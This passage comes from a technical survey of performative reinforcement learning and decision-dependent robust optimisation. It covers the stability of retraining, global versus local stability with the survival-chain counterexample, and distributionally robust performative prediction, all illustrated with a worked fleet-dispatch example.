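The condition on λ is very strict. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a fixed kernel and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, the threshold for λ is about 6,800. The penalty is then at least 85,000 for every policy, whereas the total reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. The learner would therefore choose its policy almost entirely to spread visits evenly. Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the result approaches both the stable and the optimal policy of the original problem as the sensitivities go to zero, so the theorem is most useful when the environment hardly reacts.

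Mandal and colleagues also cover a learner who sees only samples from each new environment, collected by the deployed policy. Each round is then an offline reinforcement learning problem, and the deployed policy must already visit whatever the next optimal policy would visit. Under their guarantee, halving the permitted distance from the stable policy takes 16 times as many samples.

### The grid-world tests

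The experiments used a small grid where a leader steers a token from a start to a goal. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, and entering a hazard carries a penalty of 0.5. Several followers can override the leader's direction by majority vote, and are penalised 0.05 for intervening. Each follower plans on a slightly altered copy of the grid, so the followers sometimes disagree with the leader. A parameter β controls how the followers respond to each new policy from the leader. They shift their behaviour smoothly when β is small and jump to whatever looks best when it is large.

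With λ fixed at 1, retraining failed to settle when β was 200. With β fixed at 10, it settled only when λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle sooner. A second method took one step towards a better policy in each round instead of fully re-optimising. It converged with small steps and diverged with large ones. When the leader had only samples, more of them brought its policy closer to the stable one, but the policy kept moving within a small neighbourhood.

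The tests used a discount factor of 0.9 and far smaller penalties than the theorem would require, which suggests that the bound is loose. They mostly measured how much the policy changed from one round to the next, so they show when retraining settles but not how the resulting policy compares with the performatively optimal one.

### Environments that adjust gradually

In the framework so far, the environment reacts immediately and fully. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment whose new kernel and rewards depend on the previous ones as well as on the policy. If the learner keeps one policy, the environment approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the limit environment it produces.

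Suppose the main road's rate moves only halfway each week towards 0.96 − 0.3x. A dispatcher who re-optimises every week, with no penalty, soon alternates between sending the fleet down the main road, at a rate of 0.76, and the side road, at 0.80. The average is 0.78, compared with 0.73 when the road reacts at once, because the fleet switches again before the road has fully responded.

Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining, all with the quadratic penalty:

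- Repeated retraining updates the policy in every round.
- Delayed repeated retraining keeps each policy for k rounds and then updates it from data on the last round alone.
- Mixed delayed repeated retraining also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, with each round supplying v times as many samples as the one before.

Waiting helps when the environment depends strongly on its own past and only weakly on the policy. The penalty that guarantees convergence can then be much smaller, and the learner retrains less often. The mixed version also needs fewer samples per round. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, its largest batch is about 37 per cent of the samples that the delayed version needs from a single round. This saving requires v to exceed 1/ε, where ε measures how strongly the environment depends on its past. Here, ε must be above 0.91.

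Waiting longer between policy updates does not replace the penalty. If the dispatcher with the slow road kept each policy for many weeks, the road would fall nearly to 0.66 or recover nearly to 0.96 before each update, and the full swings would return.

Rank and colleagues tested the three methods on a similar grid, with 20 trials. The second agent's new policy was a weighted average of its old policy and its response to the leader. The mixed version settled fastest both when the weight on the new response was 0.5 and when it was 0.15. They measured each run's distance from the average of its own last ten occupancy measures, so a run that settled on a poor policy would have scored as well as one that settled on a good policy.

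### Problems with many states

The threshold for λ grows with the number of states, which rules out large problems. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state-action pair by D known features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The environment then reacts only through the parameters of the linear model. Both the penalty and the number of samples needed depend on D instead of the number of states.

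In the smaller problems, retraining converges for any sensitivity if λ is large enough. Here, Mandal and Radanović also require the sensitivity of the transitions to be below a fixed cap, which a larger λ does not raise. The cap shrinks with the square of 1 − γ, so an agent that looks ten times further ahead can tolerate only a hundredth of the sensitivity. Mandal and Radanović also assume that any two different occupancy measures differ noticeably in their features. Otherwise, the learner could settle on a measure that has the same features as the stable one but prescribes different behaviour.

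### Searching for the optimal policy

Retraining aims for stability because this requires knowing only the current environment. Finding the optimal policy also requires knowing how the environment would change if the policy changed. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, account for this by deploying pairs of nearby policies and using the difference in value to estimate the slope of V(π, π). Their algorithm then moves the policy in the direction in which the estimated value increases.

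In the fleet example, a trial at x = 0.15 gives 0.817 and one at x = 0.25 gives 0.821. The slope between them is 0.04, so the dispatcher should raise the share above 0.2. The search stops at the optimum, x = 0.267, where the slope is zero.

A search that follows the slope could stop at a local peak. Chen and Huang rule this out under four conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, the rate of that response must also change smoothly, and every policy must visit every state often enough. They also add a bonus for spreading probability over actions, which must be large relative to the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Any point where the slope is zero is then optimal, and their algorithm reaches one in polynomial time. The resulting policy is optimal for reward plus bonus, so it can differ from the policy with the highest reward alone. In their experiments, the algorithm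 found the optimal policy more effectively than existing methods.

Small trials are informative only if the dispatcher can measure the difference. With random arrivals, separating 0.817 from 0.821 at the 95 per cent level takes about 74,000 trucks at each share, or more than a year each at a thousand trucks a week. Detecting the change in the main road's own rate takes far fewer trucks, because that rate falls from 0.915 to 0.885 between the same two shares. A dispatcher who knows that the reaction works through congestion can estimate the road's response and calculate the optimum. Trials of the overall rate don't require that knowledge, but they need far more data.

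### Stability for a mixture of policies

All these methods assume that the environment responds smoothly to the policy, but some environments change abruptly. Suppose the main road's on-time rate is 0.90 while it carries up to half the fleet and 0.70 once it carries more. Then no share of trucks on the main road is stable, because the road looks better to every truck when it carries half the fleet or less, and no truck should use it when it carries more.

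Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that performative prediction can avoid this problem by randomising over models. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how far the same approach works for policies. The learner keeps a mixture, draws one policy from it at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to the policy drawn. The mixture's global gap is

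max over π′ of E[V(π′, π)] − E[V(π, π)]

where E averages over policies π drawn from the mixture. The gap is zero if no single policy π′ would have done better on average in the environments that the mixture produced. The alternative π′ does not face its own reaction.

Suppose the dispatcher uses a share of 0.50 in half the weeks and 0.51 in the others. The main road's average rate is then 0.80, the same as the side road's, so with those weekly rates held fixed, any constant share would average 0.80. The dispatcher's actual choices average 0.7995, a gap of 0.0005. But using a share of 0.50 every week would have changed the rates and given 0.85 each week.

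A mixture of policies differs from a single policy that mixes actions. With the original road, a constant share of 0.533 is stable, but sending the whole fleet by the main road in 53.3 per cent of weeks and by the side road in the rest gives 0.725 on average, because the road reacts to each week's choice.

Mandal shows that sequential problems need a second, weaker notion. Let Δ(s, π′) be the gain from following π′ for one action in state s and then returning to the deployed policy. The global gap sums these gains, weighting each state by how often π′ would visit it, while the local gap weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it. A small local gap therefore means no small change would improve the policy, but a complete change still might.

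An algorithm called weighted Hedge makes the local gap as small as desired. After deployment t, it updates the probability of each action by

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(η · w_t(s) · Q_t(s, a))

where Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, w_t(s) is how often that policy visits the state, and η is a step size. Actions that did well become gradually more likely. The result is an even mixture of all T deployed policies, with a local gap of at most

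(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(S · ln A / (2T))

where A is the number of actions. Mandal needs no assumption about the environment map, which may be discontinuous or even hostile. Hedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, so it doesn't matter how the environment chose them.

The guarantee requires many deployments. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the total return is at most 10, and reducing the bound on the gap to 1 takes about 69,000 deployments. The learner must also store every deployed policy to draw from them.

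### The survival chain

Mandal proves that global stability cannot be reached in the same way, using a counterexample called the survival chain. (Mandal reports using an AI model, Fable 5, to generate it.) The agent is rewarded only if it survives H stages in a row. At each stage it chooses action 1 or action 2. One action is safe, and the other fails with probability 2ε. The safe action is 1 at every stage in environment A and 2 at every stage in environment B. The environment map assigns each deployed policy whichever environment is worse for it.

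The table gives the chance of surviving ten stages when the risky action fails with probability 0.2.

| Policy | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.554 |
| Always action 2 | 0.107 | 1 | 0.554 |
| Random choice at each stage | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

Two policies choose almost at random, one slightly favouring action 1 and the other action 2. The environment is B under the first policy and A under the second. An even mixture of the two therefore faces each environment half the time and survives with probability about 0.349. At any single stage, both actions are safe equally often, so no small change helps, and the local gap approaches zero as the policies' preferences weaken.

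Always choosing action 1, however, would have survived with probability 0.554 in the same environments. With this policy, the whole chain is safe in one environment and very dangerous in the other, and the average survival probability is higher than with a moderate risk at every stage. The advantage comes from making the same choice ten times, so testing one stage at a time cannot detect it.

Mandal proves that every mixture has this problem. Whatever policy the learner deploys, the environment limits its survival probability to (1 − ε)^H, which is 0.349 here. The two constant policies have an average survival probability of 0.554 in either environment, so at least one of them beats the mixture by 0.205 or more. More data or a better algorithm would not help.

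Despite the large gap, the nearly random mixture is as good as anything the learner could deploy, because no policy can achieve a survival probability above 0.349. If the learner deployed "always action 1", the environment would switch to B and the survival probability would be 0.107. Global stability fails here because the alternative policy is evaluated in environments that it would not produce.

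### How much of the gap remains

Global stability is achievable to within some margin if the environment's reactions are bounded. Mandal assumes that every kernel the policies can produce lies within a distance ε_P of one reference kernel, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probabilities. Every reaction then falls in an uncertainty set of radius ε_P, and the map from policies to kernels may jump freely inside it. For the fleet, the main road's rate runs from 0.66 to 0.96, so the reference rate is the midpoint, 0.81, and ε_P is 0.30.

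Under this assumption, Hedge without the weights w_t(s) brings the global gap down to at most

γ · ε_P / (1 − γ)³

plus a term that vanishes as the number of deployments grows. The proof uses the fact that the alternative policy would visit the states about equally often in all the environments. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 900 · ε_P. Since the total return is at most 10, the result gives no information once ε_P exceeds about 0.011.

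Mandal also proves a lower bound for a learner who sees only trajectories from the policies it has deployed. There are K actions, and K − 1 of them succeed half the time. The hidden action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε_P/2 if the policy uses it less than half the time, and 1/2 − ε_P/2 otherwise. For at least one choice of the hidden action, the expected gap is at least

γ · ε_P / (8(1 − γ))

The theorem proves this floor only when there are K ≥ 20 actions and the learner has at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, though Mandal calls the floor unavoidable. With 20 actions and an ε_P of 0.1, the limit is 83 trajectories. With enough data, the learner can close the gap in this example. The example has only one real decision, at the start, so the local and global gaps are equal and weighted Hedge drives both towards zero.

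The survival chain gives a smaller floor, but no amount of data removes it. With two stages, ε_P = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every mixture has a global gap of at least 0.02, on returns of up to 8.1. This floor grows with the square of ε_P, whereas the gap guaranteed for Hedge grows in proportion to ε_P, and no result yet shows which is closer to the smallest achievable gap when data are plentiful. Mandal also leaves open whether one algorithm can achieve both local and global stability, since weighted Hedge has a guarantee only for the local gap and unweighted Hedge only for the global one.

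With several learners, the local result still holds for each of them, again without any assumption about the environment map. The global result fails even if the environment is fixed, because a second player can play the map's role by choosing which action is safe. Mandal recovers approximate global stability for potential games, in which a single function tracks how each player's gains change, if that function changes smoothly with the policies.

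### Losses before and after stability

Convergence results describe where retraining ends but give little information about the deployments along the way. The penalised dispatcher in the earlier table eventually reaches 0.821, but only after a week at 0.66 and another at 0.80. Hedge's guarantee is an average over all deployments, so a few hundred disastrous ones among 69,000 would hardly affect it. None of these methods guarantees a minimum performance for any single deployment, as a robust policy does within its uncertainty set. They also treat each estimated environment as correct, unlike worst-case versions of the problem.

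Gradual updates avoid the large swings but can still lose value. Suppose the dispatcher starts from the old mix and moves a few trucks each week towards whichever road has the better rate. The share rises from 0.2 to 0.533, passing the optimum at 0.267. The on-time rate rises from 0.820 to 0.821 and then falls to 0.800. Each update past the optimum lowers the on-time rate, even though it looks like an improvement at the rates the dispatcher has just observed.

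A problem can also have several stable policies, some much better than others. Suppose the main road's rate is always 0.70, and the city maintains the side road in proportion to the trucks that use it. The side road's rate is then 0.95 with the whole fleet on it and 0.60 with none. Using only the main road is stable, since 0.70 is better than 0.60. Using only the side road is also stable, and gives 0.95. A dispatcher who starts with 80 per cent of the fleet on the main road finds the side road at 0.67, moves everyone to the main road and stays there. From then on, both roads perform as the dispatcher's model predicts, so further retraining would not send any trucks by the side road.

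## Uncertainty sets that move with the decision

Retraining does not guarantee a minimum level of performance for any single deployment. A fixed uncertainty set can, but if it is wide enough to contain every reaction, a policy that sends a small share of trucks down the main road is penalised for congestion that only a large share would cause.

The designer can instead give each policy its own uncertainty set. U(π) contains the environments that might result from deploying π, and the objective becomes

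maximise over policies π the minimum over kernels P in U(π) of R(π, P)

The floor holds if the kernel that π actually produces lies in U(π). This condition has to be met only for the policy the designer deploys. If the set for another policy is wrong, the designer may reject a better policy, but the floor for the deployed policy still holds.

### Two roads and an uncertain response

The fleet's records give a main-road rate of 0.90 at a share of x = 0.2. Suppose the dispatcher believes that the rate falls in a straight line as the share rises, but knows only that the slope k lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The main-road rate is then 0.90 − k(x − 0.2). If the side road stays at 0.80, the fleet's overall rate is

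0.80 + 0.10x − k · x(x − 0.2)

The worst case is the steepest slope above the old share and the shallowest slope below it, where the road recovers least when trucks leave. The table also shows a wider range for k and the result if the true k is 0.3, as in the earlier examples.

| Share on main road | Main-road rate, k from 0.2 to 0.4 | Guaranteed overall rate, k from 0.2 to 0.4 | Guaranteed overall rate, k from 0.1 to 0.5 | Overall rate if k = 0.3 |
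|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.8200 | 0.8200 | 0.8200 |
| 0.225 | 0.890 to 0.895 | 0.8203 | 0.8197 | 0.8208 |
| 0.267 | 0.873 to 0.887 | 0.8196 | 0.8178 | 0.8213 |
| 0.533 | 0.767 to 0.833 | 0.7822 | 0.7644 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.58 to 0.74 | 0.5800 | 0.5000 | 0.6600 |

The worst-case choice is x = 0.225, with a guaranteed rate of 0.820. A single fixed set would have to contain every main-road rate from 0.58 to 0.98, and the robust choice would then be to send every truck by the side road, for a rate of 0.80. Choosing x = 0.225 improves on the old mix by only about one truck in 4,000. Its main benefit is avoiding the share of 1 under the original robust policy.

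If k may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the worst-case choice returns to the old share of 0.2. At that share, one more truck on the main road gains 0.10 over the side road, but the trucks already there lose 0.2k in total. The gain and the loss are equal at k = 0.5, so a dispatcher who cannot rule out that slope has no reason to add a truck. Because the uncertainty set widens as the share moves away from the recorded one, it penalizes departures from the old policy, which the original robust objective did not do.

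These figures leave out sampling error. Adding the original margin of 0.05 to both roads lowers the guaranteed rate by 0.05 but does not change the choice of 0.225.

### Decision-dependent sets in robust optimisation

Operations researchers developed sets of this kind for planning problems in which a decision changes what can go wrong. In *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Nohadani and Sharma (2016) give the example of a planner choosing a route through a small road network. Any link may take up to 50 per cent longer than normal, but the total delay is limited, so if one link has its full delay, the others have none. The planner may also pay to protect one link, which cuts its largest possible delay to 10 per cent.

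| Plan | Normal length | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route in normal conditions | 95 | 127 |
| Robust route, no protection | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Route and protected link chosen together | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The third route contains a link of length 64. Without protection, its worst case would be 127.3, which makes it a poor choice. It becomes the best choice because the planner can shrink the uncertainty on that link.

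In *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, Zhang and Feng (2020) distinguish three ways in which a decision can affect uncertainty, and one product can show all of them:

- The decision changes the set's shape or size. A company that raises its price changes the range of possible demand.
- The decision determines which uncertain quantities exist at all. Demand for a product is irrelevant if the company never launches it.
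- The decision determines whether and when the planner learns a value. A contract can fix the date by which a customer must order.

The main road's reaction changes the shape of the uncertainty set. A week at x = 0.3 would also reveal k. If k turned out to be 0.2, the dispatcher could move to a share of 0.35 and get a rate of 0.8245. If k turned out to be 0.4, the best rate would be 0.820, which the dispatcher can already guarantee without a trial. A planner who looks only at the worst case therefore sees no value in learning k. Zhang and Feng call it a misconception that robust models must use a worst-case objective. A planner can require a minimum rate in every case and maximise something else, such as the average over the likely values of k, which would give the trial some value.

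Robust problems are harder to solve when the uncertainty set depends on the decision. An ordinary robust linear problem is tractable when its set is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if the sides shift in proportion to the decision. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. The decision assigns values to the variables, and the set shrinks to a single harmless point exactly when those values satisfy every clause, so a method that always finds the best decision would also solve the puzzle.

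If the decisions that affect the set are yes-or-no choices, Nohadani and Sharma can rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard software exists. They give no such reformulation for continuous decisions, such as the fleet's share. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) lets a set of probability distributions depend on the decision and treats five ways of defining that set. Some of the resulting problems are non-convex, so a search can stop at a local optimum, and Luo and Mehrotra leave efficient algorithms to later work. These limits matter for a policy with many adjustable parts, but not for the fleet, where a search over one number is easy.

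### A ball around each predicted response

Researchers also use such sets in performative prediction, where a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from each model, plays the part of an environment map. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a nominal map, D, the designers' best estimate of the true one. They surround each of its values with a ball of radius ρ, measured by relative entropy. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on a data point Z, the objective is

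minimise over θ the maximum of E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all distributions of Z within ρ of D(θ)

For a single on-time rate, an uncertainty set of radius 0.04 extends down to about 0.81 when centered at 0.90 and to about 0.52 when centered at 0.66.

The inner maximum equals the minimum of an expression in one extra variable, μ:

min over μ ≥ 0 of { μ · log E[exp(ℓ(Z; θ)/μ)] + μρ }

where the expectation is over the nominal distribution D(θ). With μ fixed, minimising over θ is an ordinary performative problem with an exponential loss, so any method for finding a performatively optimal model can solve it. Xue and Sun alternate between updating θ and updating μ. The exponential gives extra weight to the data points with the largest losses. A designer can also skip the radius and fix α = 1/μ directly, a version they call tilting.

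Even if the nominal map is wrong, the robust model's worst-case loss is an upper bound on its true loss, as long as the ball around D(θ) contains the true distribution for the chosen θ. Xue and Sun also bound how much worse the robust model can be than the true optimum, θ*. For small ρ, their bound is √(ρ · Var), where Var is the variance of the loss at θ*.

The condition for this second bound is too weak, because it requires the ball to contain the true distribution only at the robust model. The proof also replaces the true loss at θ* with the nominal loss. A nominal map can be exact at the robust model and greatly overestimate the loss at θ*, and then the method fails to choose θ*, the better model, however small ρ is. If the balls contain the true distribution at both models, the same proof gives a bound of about 2√(2ρ · Var). With ρ = 0.04 and a variance of 0.09, that is 0.17, which is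 larger than most of the differences between policies in the fleet example. If the ball does not contain the true distribution at the robust model, Xue and Sun add a term that grows with the distance between the two, so the bound weakens gradually.

Xue and Sun tested the method on credit scoring with 14,878 records. A lender predicts which applicants will default, and applicants change three of their nine features to get a better score, each by ε times the model's weight on it. The nominal map assumed ε = 0.5, while the true value ranged from 0 to 1. Performance was measured by the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for defaulters and non-defaulters. With a radius of 0.04, the robust model had a lower balanced error rate than the plain optimum at every true value of ε. This was possible even at 0.5, where the nominal map was right, because both models were trained on a smooth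 loss rather than the error rate. On the training loss, a larger radius gave more even results across the values of ε, but a radius that was too large did worse than no radius.

In another test, on synthetic data, the nominal map described the whole population, 80 per cent of which belonged to a majority group. Stronger tilting narrowed the gap in loss between the majority and the minority but raised the average loss.

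### Robust stability and robust optimality

A relative-entropy ball can only reweight outcomes that the nominal distribution already allows. Applicants who react to a lender may take on feature values that nobody had before, and a Wasserstein ball can include these because it measures how far each data point moves. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, use a family of sets that includes Wasserstein balls, and define robust versions of the two usual solutions:

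- A decision is robust performatively optimal if it has the lowest worst-case loss when each decision faces its own uncertainty set.
- A decision is robust performatively stable if it has the lowest worst-case loss when every alternative faces the set that this decision produces.

To compare them, suppose the dispatcher knows that the main road's rate centres on 0.96 − 0.3x, but allows for an error of up to 0.05 either way on that road and none on the side road.

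| Solution | Share on main road | Worst-case overall rate | Overall rate at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.533 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| Robust stable | 0.367 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Optimal | 0.267 | 0.808 | 0.821 |
| Robust optimal | 0.183 | 0.810 | 0.819 |

Robustness improves the stable solution here because the margin applies to the road that a stable dispatcher overuses. A margin of 0.05 on both roads would leave the stable share at 0.533.

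Jia and colleagues look for the stable solution by repeated robust retraining. In each round, the learner builds the uncertainty set around the data from the last deployment and finds the best worst-case decision. The distance between any two starting decisions changes by a factor of at most

εβ / (γ + c)

per round, where ε is the sensitivity, β measures the smoothness of the loss, γ is the loss's own curvature and c is the curvature that the robust set adds. Retraining converges if the factor is below 1. For one class of losses, protecting against the worst case in the set is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and c then grows in proportion to the radius. A larger set therefore speeds up convergence, much as the dispatcher's penalty of 0.2x² stopped the fleet from swinging between roads. Jia and colleagues also show that the worst-case loss of the stable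 decision exceeds that of the optimal one by at most 2ε²L²/(γ + c), where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

The fleet's margins, by contrast, lower each road's rate by a fixed amount and add no curvature, so a dispatcher who retrains robustly still sends the whole fleet down one road and then the other.

Jia and colleagues ran 50 trials of 50 retraining rounds each, using 200 training records and about 3,600 test records from the same public credit dataset. The robust method had little advantage when applicants reacted weakly but did consistently better when they reacted strongly. Robust retraining diverged when the reaction was too strong.

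Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the size of the set depend on the decision as well. They replace the fixed radius with a penalty, λ(θ), on moving data. The adversary moves each data point to where the loss minus the penalty is highest, and the learner trains on the moved points. A higher penalty means a smaller set. They prove convergence both for full retraining and for taking one gradient step per round, under limits on the sensitivity in each case.

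In their simulation, also on the credit data, full retraining settled within 20 rounds at sensitivities of up to 100, while the gradient version began to oscillate at 100. After applicants had adapted, plain training was the most accurate at a sensitivity of zero, and the robust methods were more accurate at every higher level tested. Accuracy also rose with sensitivity. Wang and colleagues attribute this to applicants' changes making the data easier to classify, so some of the gain may be specific to this simulation. All the credit experiments by the three groups use the same dataset and the same simulated rule for how applicants react.

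Retraining doesn't require knowing in advance how decisions change the environment, but each round's uncertainty set is based only on the environment the last decision produced. A dispatcher who starts from the old mix with a margin of 0.05 therefore moves the whole fleet to the main road in the first round. The worst-case loss becomes a reliable limit on the actual loss only once the decisions have nearly stopped changing.

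### Several steps

An MDP involves decisions in many states, whereas prediction involves one decision per deployment. For a fixed policy π, U(π) is an ordinary set, so evaluating π is no harder than before, and the robust Bellman equation applies if the set is rectangular. Improving the policy is harder because the Bellman equation improves the action in one state at a time, but if U depends on the whole policy, changing one action can shift the kernel in every other state.

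The state-by-state method still works if the kernel in each state reacts only to what the policy does in that state. With d(a) for the probability of taking action a, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over d of min over p in U(s, d) of Σ d(a) · { r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

where the first sum is over actions and the second over next states. Each application still shrinks errors by the factor γ. The fleet example, which has one state, is a special case.

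Zhang and Feng's framework handles multistage problems in which decisions at each stage alter the uncertainty set. They apply it to capacity planning and to maintenance with inspections. They keep the computation manageable by using polyhedral sets and restricting how later decisions may depend on what the planner has learned. Jia and colleagues describe a related method by Yu and Shen, in which the set of distributions at each stage depends on earlier decisions and the problem becomes a mixed-integer program.

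These methods can handle reactions to what the agent has already done, because a modeller can record earlier decisions in the state. People may also react to what a policy would do in situations that have not arisen. If other drivers know that the fleet moves to the side road whenever it snows, they may change their winter plans before the first snowfall. Mandal's bounds on global stability allow the kernel to depend on the whole policy, but they place every kernel in one ball around a single reference. Combining the two approaches would require a ball around each policy's own kernel and a way to search over policies when those balls move together.

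### Estimating the response from a few policies

Decision-dependent sets also require an estimate of how the environment responds, and designers have data from only a few deployed policies. Xue and Sun illustrate this with a linear map in which the data shift by A · θ, where A is an unknown matrix. Each new deployment shows the effect of moving θ in one direction, so a model with nine parameters needs ten suitably different deployments, including the baseline, to determine A.

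In one test, the designers had data from only three deployed models, which showed how strongly applicants adjusted two of the nine features. The nominal map treated the other seven as fixed, but their true response ranged from −1 to 1. A model with a tilt of α = 0.5 had a lower balanced error than the plain optimum throughout that range, although the plain optimum had the lower loss when the seven features were fixed.

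The designers still have to choose the radius. One of Xue and Sun's methods starts from the designers' list of plausible maps and picks the smallest radius that covers all of them at the resulting decision. If the dispatcher's central estimate of k is 0.3 and the list runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the required margin on the main-road rate is 0.1 times the distance from the old share, or 0.0025 at x = 0.225 and 0.08 at x = 1. Their other method uses a small sample from the new environment, which is available only after some deployment there.

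Designers can also assume a general shape for the response. Luo and Mehrotra describe work by Hu and colleagues on a shop that does not know how demand depends on price. The uncertainty set in that work contains a family of decreasing, convex demand curves built from past sales. Assuming this shape is much less restrictive than assuming a straight line, but a convex curve would not fit traffic that flows freely until a road is crowded and then jams.

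The dispatcher's assumption of a straight line can be wrong in either direction. If the main road keeps its rate of 0.90 up to a share of 0.6, choosing 0.225 yields 0.8225, which is above the guaranteed 0.820 but well below the possible 0.86. If the road instead jams at a share of 0.21 and its rate drops to 0.70, the same choice yields 0.7775, which is below the guarantee.

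## Whether reactions to an agent's own policy fall outside a set fixed in advance

A designer needs a decision-dependent uncertainty set only if reactions would carry the environment out of a fixed one. The argument that they are especially likely to do so has five steps:

1. Designers fit the uncertainty set to records made under earlier policies.
2. The radius of the set measures the sampling error in those records.
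3. Optimisation over the set picks a policy unlike the earlier ones.
4. Other people and agents respond to that policy, sometimes strategically.
5. The kernel therefore moves in a direction that does not appear in the records, by an amount unrelated to the radius.

The fleet example satisfies all five steps by construction, so it cannot show how often they hold elsewhere.

### How far the kernel moves

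The definition of an uncertainty set does not tie its radius to sampling error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that the radius depends on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation or from a mismatch between the model and the deployed environment. A designer can therefore widen the radius to allow for the environment's reaction to the policy, but cannot use data collected under a single policy to estimate how much.

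If the designer computes the radius from the data, it shrinks as records accumulate, while the reaction stays the same size. Suppose the main road's on-time rate is 0.90 at the old share of 0.2 and falls by k for each unit increase in share. The rate stays within a radius m as long as k times the change in share is at most m. The table gives the largest share that meets this condition for the original radius and for the radius computed from ten times as many records.

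| Sensitivity k | Largest share, radius 0.05 | Largest share, radius 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

If the road reacts weakly, the original set covers its reaction to every policy the dispatcher could choose. But a set built from more records can exclude the same weak reaction.

The set can also be built from several known kernels. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* gives the example of one kernel for each pattern of demand. The set is tight when the kernels are similar and wide when they differ. If the fleet had records with shares of 0.1 and 0.3 of its vehicles on the main road, mixtures of the two kernels would cover main-road rates from 0.87 to 0.93. That range reflects a real reaction, but it excludes the rate of 0.66 that follows when the whole fleet uses the road.

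Whether optimisation picks a policy far from the old one depends on the objective. The robust objective for the two roads has no term for this distance, so the main road's share of the fleet jumped from 0.2 to 1. Optimisation also favours options whose records look good because few trucks used them, and these are the most likely to do worse than their records. The main road's rate was 0.90 partly because it carried only a fifth of the fleet. An option that improves with use looks poor while it is underused, so the optimiser does not choose it.

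### Which way the kernel moves

A reaction can fall outside the set without taking results below the worst-case guarantee. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts that predict which students may not graduate and then give those students extra help. More of them graduate than the model predicted, which is what the schools wanted.

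Strategic reactions are less likely to be helpful. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) imagine a company that tests a careful and an aggressive driving style for autonomous cars, choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, so they behave the same way every day, and the careful style does better. Once the company deploys careful cars widely, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Trips take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of human drivers bullying timid autonomous cars.

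Here the caution itself provokes the reaction, and even a randomised trial of the same driving style would miss it.

A designer can sometimes cover strategic behaviour with a fixed set by basing the set on what other agents are able to do. For example, the number of cars in a town limits how much congestion its drivers can cause, whatever they know about the fleet. Such a set can contain every reaction, but it is usually wide.

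### Wider sets and capped policies

Widening both margins to 0.24 made the floor of 0.66 true but left every truck on the main road. Any equal margins lead to the same choice. If both roads have a margin of m, the worst-case overall rate is

(0.90 − m)x + (0.80 − m)(1 − x) = 0.80 − m + 0.10x

The margin lowers the guarantee by the same amount at every share, so the best share is always 1. The choice changes only if the main road's margin exceeds the side road's by more than 0.10.

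A limit on the policy works better in this example. Suppose the dispatcher keeps the original set but sends at most 30 per cent of the fleet by the main road. The worst-case rate still rises with every truck sent by that road, so the robust choice is x = 0.3. The table compares this choice with the old mix and the uncapped choice for three sensitivities.

| Sensitivity k | Old mix, x = 0.2 | Capped, x = 0.3 | Uncapped, x = 1 |
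|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 0.820 | 0.821 | 0.660 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.500 |

At the true sensitivity of 0.3, the capped policy achieves a rate of 0.821, almost the best possible. If the road is more sensitive than that, the capped policy does 0.005 worse than the old mix, while the uncapped policy does 0.32 worse. If the road doesn't react, the capped policy falls 0.07 short of what the fleet could have achieved.

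Staying inside the set does not ensure an improvement. The largest share that keeps the main road within its margin is 0.367, and the overall rate at that share is 0.818, slightly below the old mix's rate. The cap also relies on the road responding gradually. If the road jams at a share of 0.21 and its rate drops to 0.70, the capped policy's overall rate is 0.77.

### A variation budget that the agent spends

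If the environment reacts, the agent's own policy changes use up the variation budget.

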